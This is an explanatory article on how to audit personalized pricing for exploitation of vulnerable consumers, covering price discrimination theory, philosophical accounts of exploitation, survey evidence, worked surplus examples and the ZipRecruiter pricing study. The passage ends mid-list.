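# Auditing personalized pricing for exploitation of vulnerable consumers

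## What is personalized pricing?

Personalized pricing means setting a price or discount for a person using data about them, such as their address, past purchases, make of phone or estimated income. Two people who ask for the same product at the same moment may then get different prices, and usually neither sees the other's. Spivack (2026), in *The Price is Right*, a guide for companies from the US non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, traces the single price for everybody to the nineteenth century. Online shops and apps have brought individual prices back in a form that needs no haggling and that buyers may never notice. Some of these systems might charge people more because they are in a hurry, confused or short of money, and an audit for exploitation checks whether a given system does.

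The practice has no settled name. Gonzaga (2018), in *Personalised Pricing in the Digital Era*, a background note for the OECD, found no legal definition and started from one that Britain's Office of Fair Trading published in 2013, in which businesses use information about individuals to set different prices "based on what the business thinks they are willing to pay". Critics call the practice "surveillance pricing", and the US Federal Trade Commission used that name for a study it began in 2024. By August 2026 the agency had switched to the more neutral "personalized pricing" in its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The critics' term has still stuck with the public, and Novak (2026), in the Gizmodo glossary *What's the Difference Between Surveillance Pricing and Dynamic Pricing?*, assumes readers have heard it.

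The last words of the British definition matter because a seller can use personal data for other reasons. An insurer that charges more to a driver with three accidents is covering a higher expected cost. The FTC accepts that prices for insurance and credit have to vary with the customer's risk. In those markets, an auditor who finds that a price depends on personal data must still work out how much of the price difference reflects cost and how much reflects the seller's estimate of what the customer will pay.

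### Willingness to pay, surplus and price sensitivity

Suppose a ride from an airport to the city centre costs the ride company $20 to provide. The most each customer would pay for it, called their willingness to pay, is $60 for Anna, $45 for Ben and $30 for Chloe. At a fare of $40, Anna and Ben ride and Chloe takes the train. Consumer surplus is a buyer's willingness to pay minus the price paid, so Anna gets $20, Ben gets $5 and Chloe gets none.

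Willingness to pay measures how much someone would pay but not their reason for paying it. Anna may accept a price of $60 because $60 is a small amount to her, or because the last train has gone and a relative is in hospital.

The company cannot observe any of these figures. It sees only who books at a given fare and who does not, but from that it can estimate price sensitivity, which is how much a person's chance of buying falls when the price rises. Suppose it compares 100 travellers who use a work email address with 100 who arrived on a budget airline. When the fare rises from $40 to $50, bookings fall from 80 to 76 among the work travellers and from 50 to 25 among the budget travellers. The budget travellers are far more price sensitive.

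### The three degrees of price discrimination

In economics, price discrimination means charging different prices for similar products when the difference does not come from cost. Economists have divided it into three degrees since Arthur Pigou's work in 1920.

- **First degree, by person.** The seller charges each buyer exactly that buyer's willingness to pay. Anna pays $60, Ben $45 and Chloe $30. All three ride, and nobody keeps any surplus.
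- **Second degree, by quantity or version.** The seller posts a menu, say a shared van, an ordinary car and a limousine, or ten rides for the price of eight, and buyers sort themselves. The seller needs no information about them.
- **Third degree, by group.** The seller divides buyers by something it can observe and sets a price for each group, as with a student fare.

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *Personalised Pricing* that price discrimination works only if the seller can tell customers apart, faces weak enough competition to price above its costs, and can keep customers from reselling to one another. Menu pricing doesn't require the seller to tell customers apart, because buyers sort themselves. An airport ride suits price discrimination well because the booking belongs to an account and the ride is hard to resell.

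Perfect first-degree discrimination is a limiting case, partly because of the mathematics of how buyers choose. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2022) models a buyer's choice as the sum of a part the firm can learn from data and a random part it can never learn, however often it observes the same buyer. Two buyers with identical data therefore get the same price, even if one would have paid double. Firms can, however, practice third-degree discrimination with extremely small groups. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a customer allow more than a billion groups (2^30), and Pigou saw that group pricing approaches the first degree as the number of groups grows.

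Firms also have commercial reasons to charge less than the most a consumer would pay. A firm that is unsure of its estimate may lower its price, since an overestimate loses the sale, and rivals can undercut it. Gonzaga describes an experiment in which people played competing sellers and knew the most each fictional buyer would pay. They charged about 64% of that amount on average, whether they had one rival or three. The participants were volunteers playing for vouchers, so the figure should not carry much weight. The FTC likewise treats the capture of all consumer surplus as a theoretical result for a monopolist with perfect information.

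### Dynamic pricing and price tests

Anna and a colleague stand on the same kerb and look up the same ride. Her phone shows $48 and his shows $41. The difference looks like personalized pricing, but two other practices could also have produced it.

Dynamic pricing changes a price over time with supply and demand, but everyone who asks at the same moment gets the same price. Two riders might see different fares for the same trip because one asked two minutes later, when more drivers had arrived. *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, a Microeconomic Insights summary of research on ride-hailing, describes platforms like Uber and Lyft as calculating fares from the length of the journey, current supply and demand, and the wait for a pickup. The fare would become personalized if the platform also used a rider's earlier choices to predict what that rider would pay for a shorter wait.

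In a price test, a seller shows randomly chosen customers different prices to learn how they respond. Here Anna got the higher fare by chance, not because of anything about her.

Shoppers have confused these three practices since the early days of online shopping. In 2000 a customer found that Amazon's DVD prices fell when he deleted his cookies, the small files that let a website recognize a returning browser. Amazon replied that it had been running a random price test and refunded those who had overpaid. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a traveller who returns to an airline's website and finds that the fare has gone up. The traveller cannot tell whether the plane has filled or the airline has taken the earlier visit as a sign of serious interest.

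An auditor can partly separate personalized pricing from dynamic pricing and random price tests. Sending requests at the same instant largely removes the effect of dynamic pricing, and sending many requests from identical customers shows how much prices vary by chance. If prices still differ with some trait of the buyer, personalization becomes the likely explanation. However, one seller may be using all three practices at once, and sellers often get the data for personalizing prices from earlier price tests. In August 2026, TechSpot credited news about the grocery delivery company Instacart with drawing attention to personalized pricing. Instacart had let retailers test different prices on individual shoppers, but that does not show whether anyone's personal data affected a price.

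### From data to price

A pricing system of this kind has four steps: collecting data, estimating each person's response to price, choosing a price, and delivering it.

**Data.** Gonzaga separates what customers volunteer (a date of birth, a delivery address), what the firm observes (past purchases, location, how fast someone clicks) and what it infers from the rest, including income, health status and "behavioural bias", meaning a customer's habitual errors of judgement. The firm may also buy data or receive it from partners; Spivack lists data brokers, financial institutions and social media among the sources. A seller doesn't need much data. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), which studies AI programs that shop on a person's behalf, cites earlier work in which browsing histories alone were highly effective for approximating the most a person would pay. It adds that an agent that faithfully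 acts on its owner's tastes and circumstances reveals this amount by how it shops, even if the seller holds no data on the owner.

One step in personalizing prices is estimating how customers respond to price. Dubé and Misra published an example from the recruitment site ZipRecruiter, whose customers are businesses, though the method also applies to consumers. For about a month in 2015, the site showed each of 7,867 new prospects who reached the payment page one of ten monthly prices at random, from $19 to $399. The usual price was $99. Random prices make the data useful because in ordinary sales records prices tend to be high when demand is high, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. At $19, 36% of prospects signed up, compared with 24% at $99 and 11% at $399.

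The researchers then fitted a model in which the chance that a customer buys at price *p* is

P(*p*) = exp(*a* + *bp*) / (1 + exp(*a* + *bp*)).

Here *a* reflects how much the customer wants the service, and *b*, normally a negative number, is the customer's price sensitivity. The researchers turned each customer's answers on the registration form into 133 yes-or-no variables and used these to estimate that customer's *a* and *b*. A statistical procedure called LASSO discarded the variables that added little to the prediction.

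**Choice of price.** The firm now looks for the price that earns the most from each customer on average, which is the margin times the chance of a sale: (*p* − *c*) × P(*p*), where *c* is the cost of serving that customer. For the model above, the best price satisfies

*p* − *c* = 1 / (|*b*| × (1 − P(*p*))).

The closer *b* is to zero, the higher the markup. The airport ride example shows the same result. The company earns $2,280 from the work travellers at a $50 fare and $1,600 at $40. It earns $750 from the budget travellers at $50 and $1,000 at $40. If it has to charge everybody the same one of these two fares, the most it can earn is $3,030, at $50. If it charges each group whichever fare earns more from that group, it earns $3,280.

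At ZipRecruiter, the model recommended prices from $126 to $6,292 a month, and about a quarter were above $399, the highest price tested. Managers told the researchers they were unlikely to go beyond $499. Such caps are part of the pricing system, and an auditor who examines only the model will miss them.

### Delivery

The last step is to present the chosen price to the customer. Spivack finds that personalization most commonly takes the form of targeted discounts and loyalty programmes, so showing customers different list prices is probably less common. *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?* (2025) models a retailer that sets a profit-maximizing price for each customer and delivers it by coupon and email.

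The ride company can do the same by listing the ride at $50 for everyone and emailing the budget travellers a $10 voucher. Each group pays what it would have paid under separate fares, but an auditor who collects list prices will record $50 every time and report that the company treats everyone alike. This has partly happened in practice. In 2014, researchers from Northeastern University compared what different accounts saw on 16 shopping and travel sites and found personalization on nine, but Gonzaga points out that their study did not account for discounts or coupons.

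The company could also keep the fare uniform and vary the booking fee. Two borrowers may get the same interest rate but different credit limits, which affects how much each can borrow and therefore how much interest each pays. A shop can leave every price alone and change the order of its search results, so that one customer has to scroll past the expensive suitcases to reach the cheap ones. Gonzaga calls this price steering and distinguishes it from personalized pricing. That distinction is reasonable as a definition but less useful for an audit, because the customer who buys the first suitcase on the page pays more either way. In a summary of company documents, FTC staff (2025) grouped tools for ranking products with tools for setting prices.

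Discounts are also hard to assess, because $10 off means little unless somebody pays the full price. If the company raised the list fare from $40 to $50 on the day it sent out the vouchers, the budget travellers still pay $40 and the work travellers pay $10 more than before. An auditor therefore needs the history of the list price as well as the final amount each person paid.

### What an audit is and who can run one

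An audit of personalized pricing is a documented check of how a pricing system affects different people, using a method that others could repeat or at least inspect. To show exploitation, an audit must establish that prices differ, that they differ because of who the buyer is, that they track a vulnerability such as urgency or financial distress, and that vulnerable people are worse off as a result. Evidence for one of these claims is often mistaken for evidence of the next.

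How much an auditor can learn depends heavily on access. Academics, journalists and consumer groups work from outside, sending requests and recording the offers they receive. They don't need permission, but they can't see the seller's data or the rule that turns it into a price. A regulator can demand documents. In the United States, the FTC can issue a 6(b) order, which compels a company to provide information without alleging a violation. In July 2024 it sent these orders to eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice. Where trade secrets are at stake, the FTC may publish what it learns only in aggregated or anonymized form. The firm has the customer data, the model and the record of every offer, and can rerun a pricing decision with one fact about the customer changed. Spivack advises companies to test their pricing data and algorithms rigorously for bias, though a company that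 does so has little reason to publish an unflattering result.

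## When does a personalized price exploit vulnerability?

For an audit, a vulnerability is something that weakens a buyer's ability to refuse an offer, compare it with others or judge it. Urgency, cognitive limits and financial distress can all do this. A buyer can be willing to pay more without being vulnerable in this sense. *Algorithmic Price Personalization*, Esposito and Grochowski's introduction to a legal handbook, gives the example of a new grandfather shopping online for baby clothes, where an algorithm might predict how much he is willing to pay. He might be annoyed to learn that a shop had raised its prices for him, but he could still close the page, try another shop or decide that a hat for a newborn isn't worth $40.

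### How each vulnerability weakens a buyer

People in urgent need will accept higher prices because they have more to lose by refusing. If Anna turns down a ride from the airport while the trains are running, she loses perhaps half an hour. After the last train she loses the night, so she will accept a much higher fare, although neither her income nor the ride has changed. She also has less time to look for another car. Urgency often comes with strong emotion, which affects how people take in information. In a 2024 review for the charity Citizens Advice, the Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that applies psychology to public policy, predicted that grieving people would be less likely to look past the first page of results on a shopping site.

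Cognitive limits mostly affect judgement. They include low literacy, poor digital skills, and difficulty with memory, planning or self-control. A buyer with one of these may not add up a price that comes in several parts. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde (2021), in *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication*, add ignorance of how selling works to the list. People use what they know about the product, the seller and the sales tactic to cope with persuasion, and a gap in any of this knowledge makes them easier to manipulate. Many shoppers probably have such a gap about personalized pricing, since someone who assumes everybody sees the same price has little reason to check it. Some will end up with a misperception, a mistaken belief about what a product is worth to them or will cost them.

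Financial distress makes it harder to refuse an offer, because a person whose bank will not lend has fewer alternatives, and it worsens judgement, because money worries take up attention. In a Citizens Advice survey, 26% of consumers said they had signed up for a subscription by accident, compared with 46% of people on Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, and 46% of people with mental health problems. The survey covered mistakes on websites, not personalized prices, and research is thin even on website design. The Behavioural Insights Team reviewed 20 common design practices and found no study of unequal effects on vulnerable people for eight of them, including drip pricing, in which fees appear one by one during checkout.

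### Vulnerable groups and vulnerable moments

The simplest way to identify vulnerable buyers is to list groups, such as children, elderly people and people on benefits. A list suits auditors, who can recruit testers by age or income and compare their prices. But Strycharz and Duivenvoorde side with consumer researchers who hold that anyone can become vulnerable, depending on their circumstances. A well-paid lawyer who learns that her mother is dying abroad will, for a few days, pay almost anything for a flight. A list of groups would leave her out and would include a wealthy pensioner who enjoys comparing prices.

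Personal data can let a firm find moments when a consumer is vulnerable. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde cite a 2017 allegation that Facebook had offered advertisers access to young users when they felt insecure or stressed. They also describe a marketing firm that found women felt less attractive on Monday mornings and recommended advertising beauty products then. The law professor Ryan Calo argues that with enough data a firm can discover how each customer departs from rational choice and profit from it.

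Heidary (2025), in *An empirical legal investigation of online price discrimination*, adopts the idea of "digital vulnerability" from Natali Helberger and her co-authors, which covers everyone who shops online. On this view, consumers are structurally unable to understand or shape their dealings with digital firms, because the firms design the websites, have more power and know more about their customers. This explains well why anyone can become a target. It is less useful for an audit, because if everyone is vulnerable, there is no less vulnerable group whose prices could serve as a comparison.

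An auditor therefore does better to treat vulnerability as a person's condition at a particular time, and to look for vulnerability signals, meaning data that reveals or predicts such a condition. A last-minute search signals urgency, and a missed payment signals financial distress. These signals can be wrong, since someone searching for a last-minute flight may be a consultant whose client is paying.

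### Exploitation in a deal that benefits both sides

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) leaves out unfairness and defines exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. On Wood's account, we usually find this shameful, but it is not wrong by definition.

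A deal that benefits both sides is harder to condemn than one that does outright harm. Suppose a trader meets a hiker lost in the desert and sells her a bottle of water for $1,000. She is better off with the water than without it, yet most people would say that the trader exploited her. The size of his share of the gain doesn't explain why. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she keeps 99.9% of the gain and the trader gets 0.1%, so if taking too large a share were what made a deal exploitative, she would be exploiting him. An auditor who measured only consumer surplus would face the same problem, because a desperate buyer can keep an enormous surplus at an outrageous price.

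The philosopher Alan Wertheimer instead compared the price with what it would be in a hypothetical competitive market without undue pressure or unequal information. The hiker is better off with the deal than with no deal, but she pays nearly $1,000 more than that fair price.

John Locke had drawn a similar line in the seventeenth century. If an anchor normally sells for £100, he wrote, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for it because he has no choice. But Locke allowed a merchant to sell corn for much more in Dunkirk, where people were close to famine, than in Ostend, provided the buyers could afford it. If merchants had to sell cheaply in Dunkirk, speculators would buy the corn and resell it, and merchants who could not offset losses in bad markets with profits in good ones would go out of business. Locke therefore let prices rise with demand across a whole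 market but not with a single buyer's distress, which is close to the modern distinction between dynamic and personalized pricing.

Wertheimer's standard has a weakness, because pressure does not always make a price unfair. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, but the shop does not wrong her. A drowning person will agree to pay $100,000 for a rescue, and most people would condemn a rescuer who asked for it. The cases differ in how strong the pressure is and perhaps in where it came from. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice that worsened the victim's position, but Robert Goodin argues that we must protect vulnerable people whatever made them vulnerable.

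An auditor can rarely settle that dispute with pricing data. An app may detect that a passenger needs a car immediately, but not whether she missed her train because of a strike or because she stayed for another drink. In practice, the auditor has to follow Goodin and count the need regardless of its cause.

Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can exploit another person by mistake. Benjamin Ferguson argues that unfair transactions, as the leading accounts define them, are so common that a charge of exploitation must also depend on the exploiter's attitude. Some accounts require the exploiter to know of the unfair advantage. On that view, managers who don't know that their software singles out distressed buyers are not exploiting anyone until they find out. An audit can show what happens to buyers without settling whether the managers are to blame, though its findings would make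 the managers aware of the problem.

### The defence of price gouging

Price gouging means sharply raising the price of necessities in an emergency. Its best-known defence is a 2008 article by Matt Zwolinski. Someone who drives a truckload of generators to a town after a hurricane and sells them at a high price does more for the town than anyone who stays home. If staying home is not wrong, Zwolinski asks, how can it be worse to offer people a trade they want to accept? High prices also ration scarce goods and attract more of them.

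In *Does everyone have a price*, Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) accept the economic part of this argument when supply is short. Higher prices for holiday cottages during school holidays give people without children a reason to go at another time, which leaves room for families. When there is plenty of supply, a higher price mainly moves money from customers to the seller.

Zwolinski himself limits the defence. He holds that demanding someone's entire net worth for a rescue from the desert is wrongful exploitation because of the terms, even if her own poor planning stranded her. The defence also fits personalized pricing badly. The man with the generators might otherwise have stayed at home, but a ride company that charges a stranded passenger extra would otherwise have sold her the ride at its usual fare, so the relevant comparison is between two prices rather than between a sale and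 no sale. A markup on one passenger that no one else sees is also unlikely to bring more drivers onto the road.

### Is it unfair to charge people different prices?

Many critics object to personalized pricing even when the buyer is under no pressure. The economist Paul Krugman called it unfair because "some people pay more just because of who they are". In *Much Ado About Price Discrimination*, Marcoux (2006) argues that this complaint assumes sellers must treat buyers equally and that equal treatment requires one price for all.

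Elegido (2011), in *The Ethics of Price Discrimination*, rejects the complaint that it is unjust to charge some customers more than others. Some products would not exist if every buyer paid the same price, because a seller with high fixed costs cannot recover them at a price close to the cost of one more unit. In many such cases the seller makes no more than an average return. Even where neither is true, Elegido argues, a customer who pays a fair price is not treated unjustly merely because someone else pays less. On this view, a personalized price could still be exploitative if the higher price is itself unfair.

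When Anna, who would pay up to $60, takes a ride that costs the company $20 to provide, the trade creates a gain of $40, which economists call the social surplus. The fare determines how she and the company split it. In *Why Online Personalized Pricing is Unfair*, the philosopher Jeffrey Moriarty (2021) argues that a retailer that personalizes its prices competes unfairly for this surplus and should either disclose the practice or stop. Disclosure would do little for a passenger with no other way home, who would still have to pay.

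Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, considers a future in which firms can work out the most that each person would pay. He argues that this would make it unreasonably burdensome for consumers to haggle or shop around, and so deprive them of the benefit that markets exist to provide. His objection applies whether or not the buyer is vulnerable, so it covers the delighted grandfather as well as the mourner. Wertheimer's and Goodin's arguments are narrower and come closer to describing what an audit for exploitation has to find.

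### Do poor buyers pay less?

Poor people are often sensitive to price, so a seller that estimates price sensitivity will often charge them less. Steinberg gives the example of a gallon of milk, for which Bill would pay up to $20 and Alex up to $4. At a single price of $5, only Bill buys, and the shop takes in $5. With personalized prices, both get milk, the shop takes in $24, and Bill, the richer man, pays more. According to *Personalised Pricing and Disclosure*, a British policy review, measures that push sellers back towards one price for all may often hurt poor people and those who search hardest for bargains.

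The argument is sound but incomplete, because price sensitivity depends on a person's alternatives as well as their income. In 2012 reporters found that the office supply chain Staples charged less online to people who had a rival shop within about 20 miles. As Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain, lower-income customers paid more on average because they had fewer shops nearby, though this was apparently not the intention.

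Distress can also raise the price a person will pay. Suppose two people need $300 until payday. One has an overdraft that would cost $10, so she will not pay a lender more than that. The other earns half as much, has no overdraft and owes rent tomorrow, so he might agree to a $90 fee. A lender that charged each of them the most they would pay would charge the poorer one nine times as much. Distress can likewise lower the price a seller will accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who, after her hotel room is burgled, will accept $100 for a phone that might fetch $1,000 if she had more time.

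Heidary points out that a "high value" customer may be someone in temporary need rather than someone rich. She also finds too little evidence to conclude that firms use the extra money from some customers to lower prices for others. Whether personalized pricing helps poor people probably depends on the product. It is more likely to help them with goods they can do without or buy elsewhere than with credit and necessities.

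### What the public thinks

Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius surveyed representative samples of Dutch adults twice in 2016. In the first survey, of 1,233 people, more than 80% found it unacceptable and unfair for an online shop to charge people different prices for the same product, and 72% leaned towards a ban. About 65% still objected when the researchers described the practice as a discount based on online behaviour, whether the discount went to the respondent or to others. However, the introduction to the questions listed the time of a visit as a possible reason for a price difference, so some people may have been objecting to dynamic pricing.

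The second survey asked 1,202 people to rate 15 practices from 1 to 7. The researchers took the percentage who chose 6 or 7 and subtracted the percentage who chose 1 or 2. Eight of the results were:

| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| Supermarket discount for loyalty card holders | +32 |
| Student discount | +27 |
| Lower price from a market vendor for people who look poor | −22 |
| Dearer umbrellas in the rain, shop almost sold out | −44 |
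| Dearer umbrellas in the rain, shop not sold out | −47 |
| Dearer air tickets when the plane is almost full | −56 |
| Dearer McDonald's at an airport, though costs are no higher | −58 |
| Dearer hotel rooms for people with Apple computers | −75 |

People hardly cared whether the shop had umbrellas to spare, which suggests that the economic defence of price gouging doesn't persuade them. They also don't welcome every price that favours the poor, as the market vendor's score shows. The researchers suggest that feeling captive explains part of the pattern, since a traveller past airport security cannot walk to a cheaper restaurant. But respondents also disliked supermarkets that charge more in streets with high rents (−48), even though shoppers there could go elsewhere.

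Older people, women, and people with less education or lower incomes were the least accepting of personalized pricing, although richer customers would normally expect to pay the higher prices. The surveys are ten years old, 57% of respondents in the first survey said they had never come across such pricing, and none of the 15 practices involved a bereavement or a debt. The surveys are good evidence that people dislike opaque price differences, but an auditor cannot use them to determine which differences exploit anyone.

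### Four cases

A theatre sells a $30 ticket to students for $20. The price depends on whether the buyer is a student, which is a rough proxy for low income, and the poorer group pays less. Elegido would have no objection as long as $30 is a fair price, and the theatre meets Moriarty's requirement by advertising the discount. Steinberg accepts similar discounts for pensioners because everyone can see whom they help and why.

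A woman pays $600 for a flight to a funeral the next day. Passengers who booked a month ago paid $250. If the airline charges everybody who books today $600, her fare is like the price of corn in Locke's Dunkirk example, a market price that applies to every buyer. Zwolinski's defence fits this case well, because high late fares help keep a few seats free for people who need them at short notice. Goodin's principle is harder to reconcile with it, since the airline presumably knows that many late bookers cannot refuse. Suppose instead that the airline charges other late bookers $450 but quotes her $600 because she has been searching for funeral flowers. Her fare is then like the price of the anchor in Locke's other example, raised because of one buyer's need. Her bank statement shows $600 in both cases, so she cannot tell which happened.

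A ride-hailing app quotes Anna, who is stranded at the airport, $55 for a ride that usually costs $40. If few drivers are working and everyone pays $55, the higher price may bring more cars. That justification doesn't apply if the app charges only her $55 because it has registered that the last train has gone and her battery is at 4%. She would have paid up to $60, so she is $5 better off than without the ride but $15 worse off than at the usual fare. A defender of price gouging would point to the $5 gain, while Wertheimer would point to the $15 loss, provided $40 is close to a fair price.

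A lender emails a loan offer to a man the day after he misses a credit card payment. The interest rate may be the same as for everybody else, with personal data affecting only the timing. If the rate is higher, part of the difference may cover the higher risk that he will not repay. Thomas Aquinas worried in the thirteenth century that people who borrow out of necessity do not consent entirely freely. The defence of price gouging also assumes that the borrower gains from the deal, which is far from certain when he is worried, distracted and unsure what the loan will cost. If the loan leaves him worse off than no loan, the lender has harmed him. But a cheap loan that replaced his card debt could save him money. An auditor would need to examine the loan terms and how the borrowers fared, as well as the timing of the offers.

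### Four claims and the evidence for each

Each of the four claims that an audit for exploitation must establish needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **Prices differ.** The evidence is a record of different people getting different final prices for the same product at the same moment, after all discounts and fees.
2. **Prices differ because of who the buyer is.** The evidence is a price that moves when an auditor changes one fact about the buyer and keeps everything else the same. The movement must be larger than the noise, which is the variation in price among identical buyers.
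3. **Prices track a vulnerability.** The evidence is a price that changes with a vulnerability signal, or with urgency, cognitive limits or distress that the auditor has measured separately, once any difference in the cost of serving the buyer has been removed. The seller need not intend it, as the Staples case shows for low income.
4. **Vulnerable people lose by it.** The evidence is a comparison between what vulnerable people pay, and whether they buy at all, and what would happen under a stated alternative, such as one price for all or the same system without the vulnerability signal.

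The theatre's student discount satisfies the first two claims and arguably the third, but it benefits people with less money. An airport restaurant may overcharge every traveller without personalizing its prices, so an audit of personalized pricing would find nothing.

A company may know that a signal would be profitable without using it. In 2016 Uber said that riders were more willing to pay higher fares when their phone batteries were running low, and that it did not act on this. In 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that Uber charged more to people with low batteries, which the company denied. The 2016 remark identifies a vulnerability signal but does not establish any of the four claims. A newspaper's test could support the first three if the phones differed only in battery level and the price gap was larger than the random variation in fares.

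The fourth claim depends heavily on what the seller would otherwise have charged. Recall the ride company that charges work travellers $50 and budget travellers $40, and suppose many of the work travellers are in a hurry. If the company would otherwise charge everybody $50, separate fares cost the hurried travellers nothing extra and save budget travellers $10 each. If it would otherwise charge everybody $40, the hurried travellers lose $10 each. The prices people paid are the same in both cases, so an auditor who reports a loss has to say which single fare the company would have chosen, and why.

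## Who gains and who loses when each buyer gets a different price?

Economists usually compare personal prices with the single price that would earn the seller the most. A small example shows what the seller and the buyers gain or lose in moving from that single price to personal prices, and what changes when a buyer is wrong about the product.

### Four buyers and one mistake

A gym sells a monthly pass, and each member costs it $5 a month. Dana thinks the pass is worth $30 to her, Erik $25, Fay $20 and Gus $10. Erik expects to go every week but will go only a couple of times, so the pass is really worth $10 to him.

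If the gym has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $20. Dana, Erik and Fay join, and the gym makes $15 on each, for a total of $45. At $25 it would make $40 from two members, and at $10 it would make $20 from four. Dana gains $10, Fay breaks even, and Erik loses $10 because he pays $20 for something worth $10. Consumer surplus is therefore zero, and total surplus (profit plus consumer surplus) is $45.

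If the gym learns the most each person would pay and charges exactly that, all four join. The gym takes in $85, and its profit is $65. Dana, Fay and Gus each pay what the pass is worth to them. Erik pays $25 and loses $15, so consumer surplus is −$15. Total surplus rises to $50.

The market has become more efficient, but Erik is worse off. The extra $5 of value comes from selling to Gus, who values the pass at more than it costs to supply but would not pay $20. Gus gains nothing, because the gym sets his price high enough to take the whole $5.

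Suppose instead that Erik goes once, hates it, and gets only $3 of value from the pass. Selling it to him wastes $2, because it costs the gym $5. But he would have joined at $20 anyway, so total surplus still rises by $5 when the gym switches to personal prices. Personal prices add waste only when they draw in someone who gets less value from the pass than it costs the gym and who would not have bought it at the single price. That happens if Erik judges correctly and Gus gets only $3 of value from his pass.

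| Who is mistaken | Single price of $20: profit, consumer surplus, total | Personal prices: profit, consumer surplus, total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45, 15, 60 | 65, 0, 65 |
| Erik, true worth $10 | 45, 0, 45 | 65, −15, 50 |
| Erik, true worth $3 | 45, −7, 38 | 65, −22, 43 |
| Gus, true worth $3 | 45, 15, 60 | 65, −7, 58 |

In the two cases where Erik is mistaken, personal pricing costs consumers $15. Dana loses $10 of that, although she made no mistake, and Erik loses $5 more than he would have lost at the single price. An auditor who found that Erik had overpaid by $15 and blamed all of it on personalization would overstate its effect on him threefold.

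### What sorting customers can do

A real gym could only sort people into groups and set a price for each, and the effect on consumers would depend on how it drew the groups.

In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2013) worked out every outcome that sorting buyers into groups could produce when a seller has no rivals and buyers know what the product is worth to them. Consumer surplus cannot fall below zero, because nobody pays more than the product is worth to them. Profit cannot fall below what the best single price earns, because the seller can always ignore the groups. Profit and consumer surplus together cannot exceed the surplus from serving everyone who values the product above its cost. They proved that each combination of profit and consumer surplus within these limits, which form a triangle on a graph, results from some way of sorting buyers.

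This example shows how much the outcomes can differ. The gym has 48 potential members, 12 of each of the four types, and none of them is mistaken.

| How the gym sets prices | People who join | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $20 | 36 | $540 | $180 |
| Each person's full willingness to pay | 48 | $780 | $0 |
| Groups that favour consumers | 48 | $540 | $240 |
| Groups that hurt consumers | 25 | $540 | $0 |

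In the grouping that favours consumers, the gym puts all 12 of the $10 people together with two people of each other type. Charging this group $10 brings in 18 members at $5 profit each, and charging it $20 brings in six members at $15 each, so both prices earn $90. If the gym picks $10, everyone in the group joins, and six of them pay far less than they would have otherwise. The other 30 people still pay $20.

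In the grouping that hurts consumers, the gym puts all the $30 people and all the $10 people in one group with three of the $25 people and five of the $20 people. It earns $300 from this group whether it charges $30, $25 or $20. A second group contains the other nine $25 people and three $20 people, and the gym earns $180 from it at either $25 or $20. The last four $20 people form a third group. If the gym always picks the highest of its equally profitable prices, only 25 people join, and each pays exactly what the pass is worth to them.

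The gym earns $540 with either grouping, so who benefits depends on which of several equally profitable prices it picks. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) also treats the choice as tie-breaking. In practice a tie is unnecessary, since slightly changing the mix of buyers in a group would make the gym prefer the lower price, and consumers would keep nearly all of the gain.

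Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, showed that one claim supporting the theorem is false as stated, but that the main result stands. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, dropped the assumption that anyone knows how many buyers value the product at each amount. If nobody values a product at more than *v* and the seller earns a profit of π per potential buyer, consumer surplus is at most π × ln(*v*/π) per potential buyer. For example, if the product costs nothing to supply, the top value is $100 and the profit is $20, consumers can gain at most about $32 each on average.

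The theorem means that an auditor who knows only that a seller sorts its customers cannot tell whether those customers gain or lose. Good and bad outcomes are not necessarily equally likely, because a seller chooses its groups to raise its own profit, and the grouping that favours consumers leaves profit unchanged. That grouping also requires randomly splitting people who value the product equally into different groups, so that some pay $10 and others $20. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that an internet company with data on buyers might arrange such groups under pressure from regulators.

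Buyers who know that sellers sort them by what they would pay also have a reason to disguise it. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models a seller who infers what a buyer would pay from friends' purchases and from how often the friends talk online. In the model, only buyers who value the product highly try to mislead the seller, by changing how much they interact. They can end up worse off than if they had not tried, and the seller's revenue hardly changes.

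*Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) identifies which changes in consumer surplus are consistent with observed prices and sales. If all of them are losses, the data show that consumers lost. If some are gains and others are losses, the data are inconclusive. This could help an auditor who has sales records but no access to the pricing model. However, the method infers what a product is worth from what people pay for it, so it would treat Erik's $25 as an accurate measure of the product's worth to him.

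### What happened at ZipRecruiter

Dubé and Misra had the data to estimate where a real seller falls in the triangle. They used the random price test at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to predict how small businesses would respond to any price. Serving one more customer costs the site almost nothing, so its revenue is nearly all profit.

The model's most profitable single price was $327 a month, while the site was charging $99. The researchers used $327 as the benchmark, arguing that a maturing company would eventually find its most profitable price. Compared with that benchmark, personalized prices raised expected profit by 19%, from $39.01 to $46.57 per prospective customer. Consumer surplus fell by 25%, from about $95 to about $71.

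Customers therefore lost about three times as much as the site gained. Personal prices raised total surplus in the gym example by bringing in Gus, but at ZipRecruiter the predicted share of prospects who signed up stayed at 12%. Low prices brought in some customers, but high prices drove away others who valued the service more.

Even so, 63% of prospects would have paid less than $327, and the median personal price was $277. A minority lost out, and some of them faced prices above $1,000. Small companies and those hiring part-time staff tended to get lower prices, while companies with generous employee benefits tended to get higher ones.

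These results depend heavily on three choices:

- **The price cap.** With the managers' limit of $499, personal prices raised profit by 8% and cut consumer surplus by only 2%.
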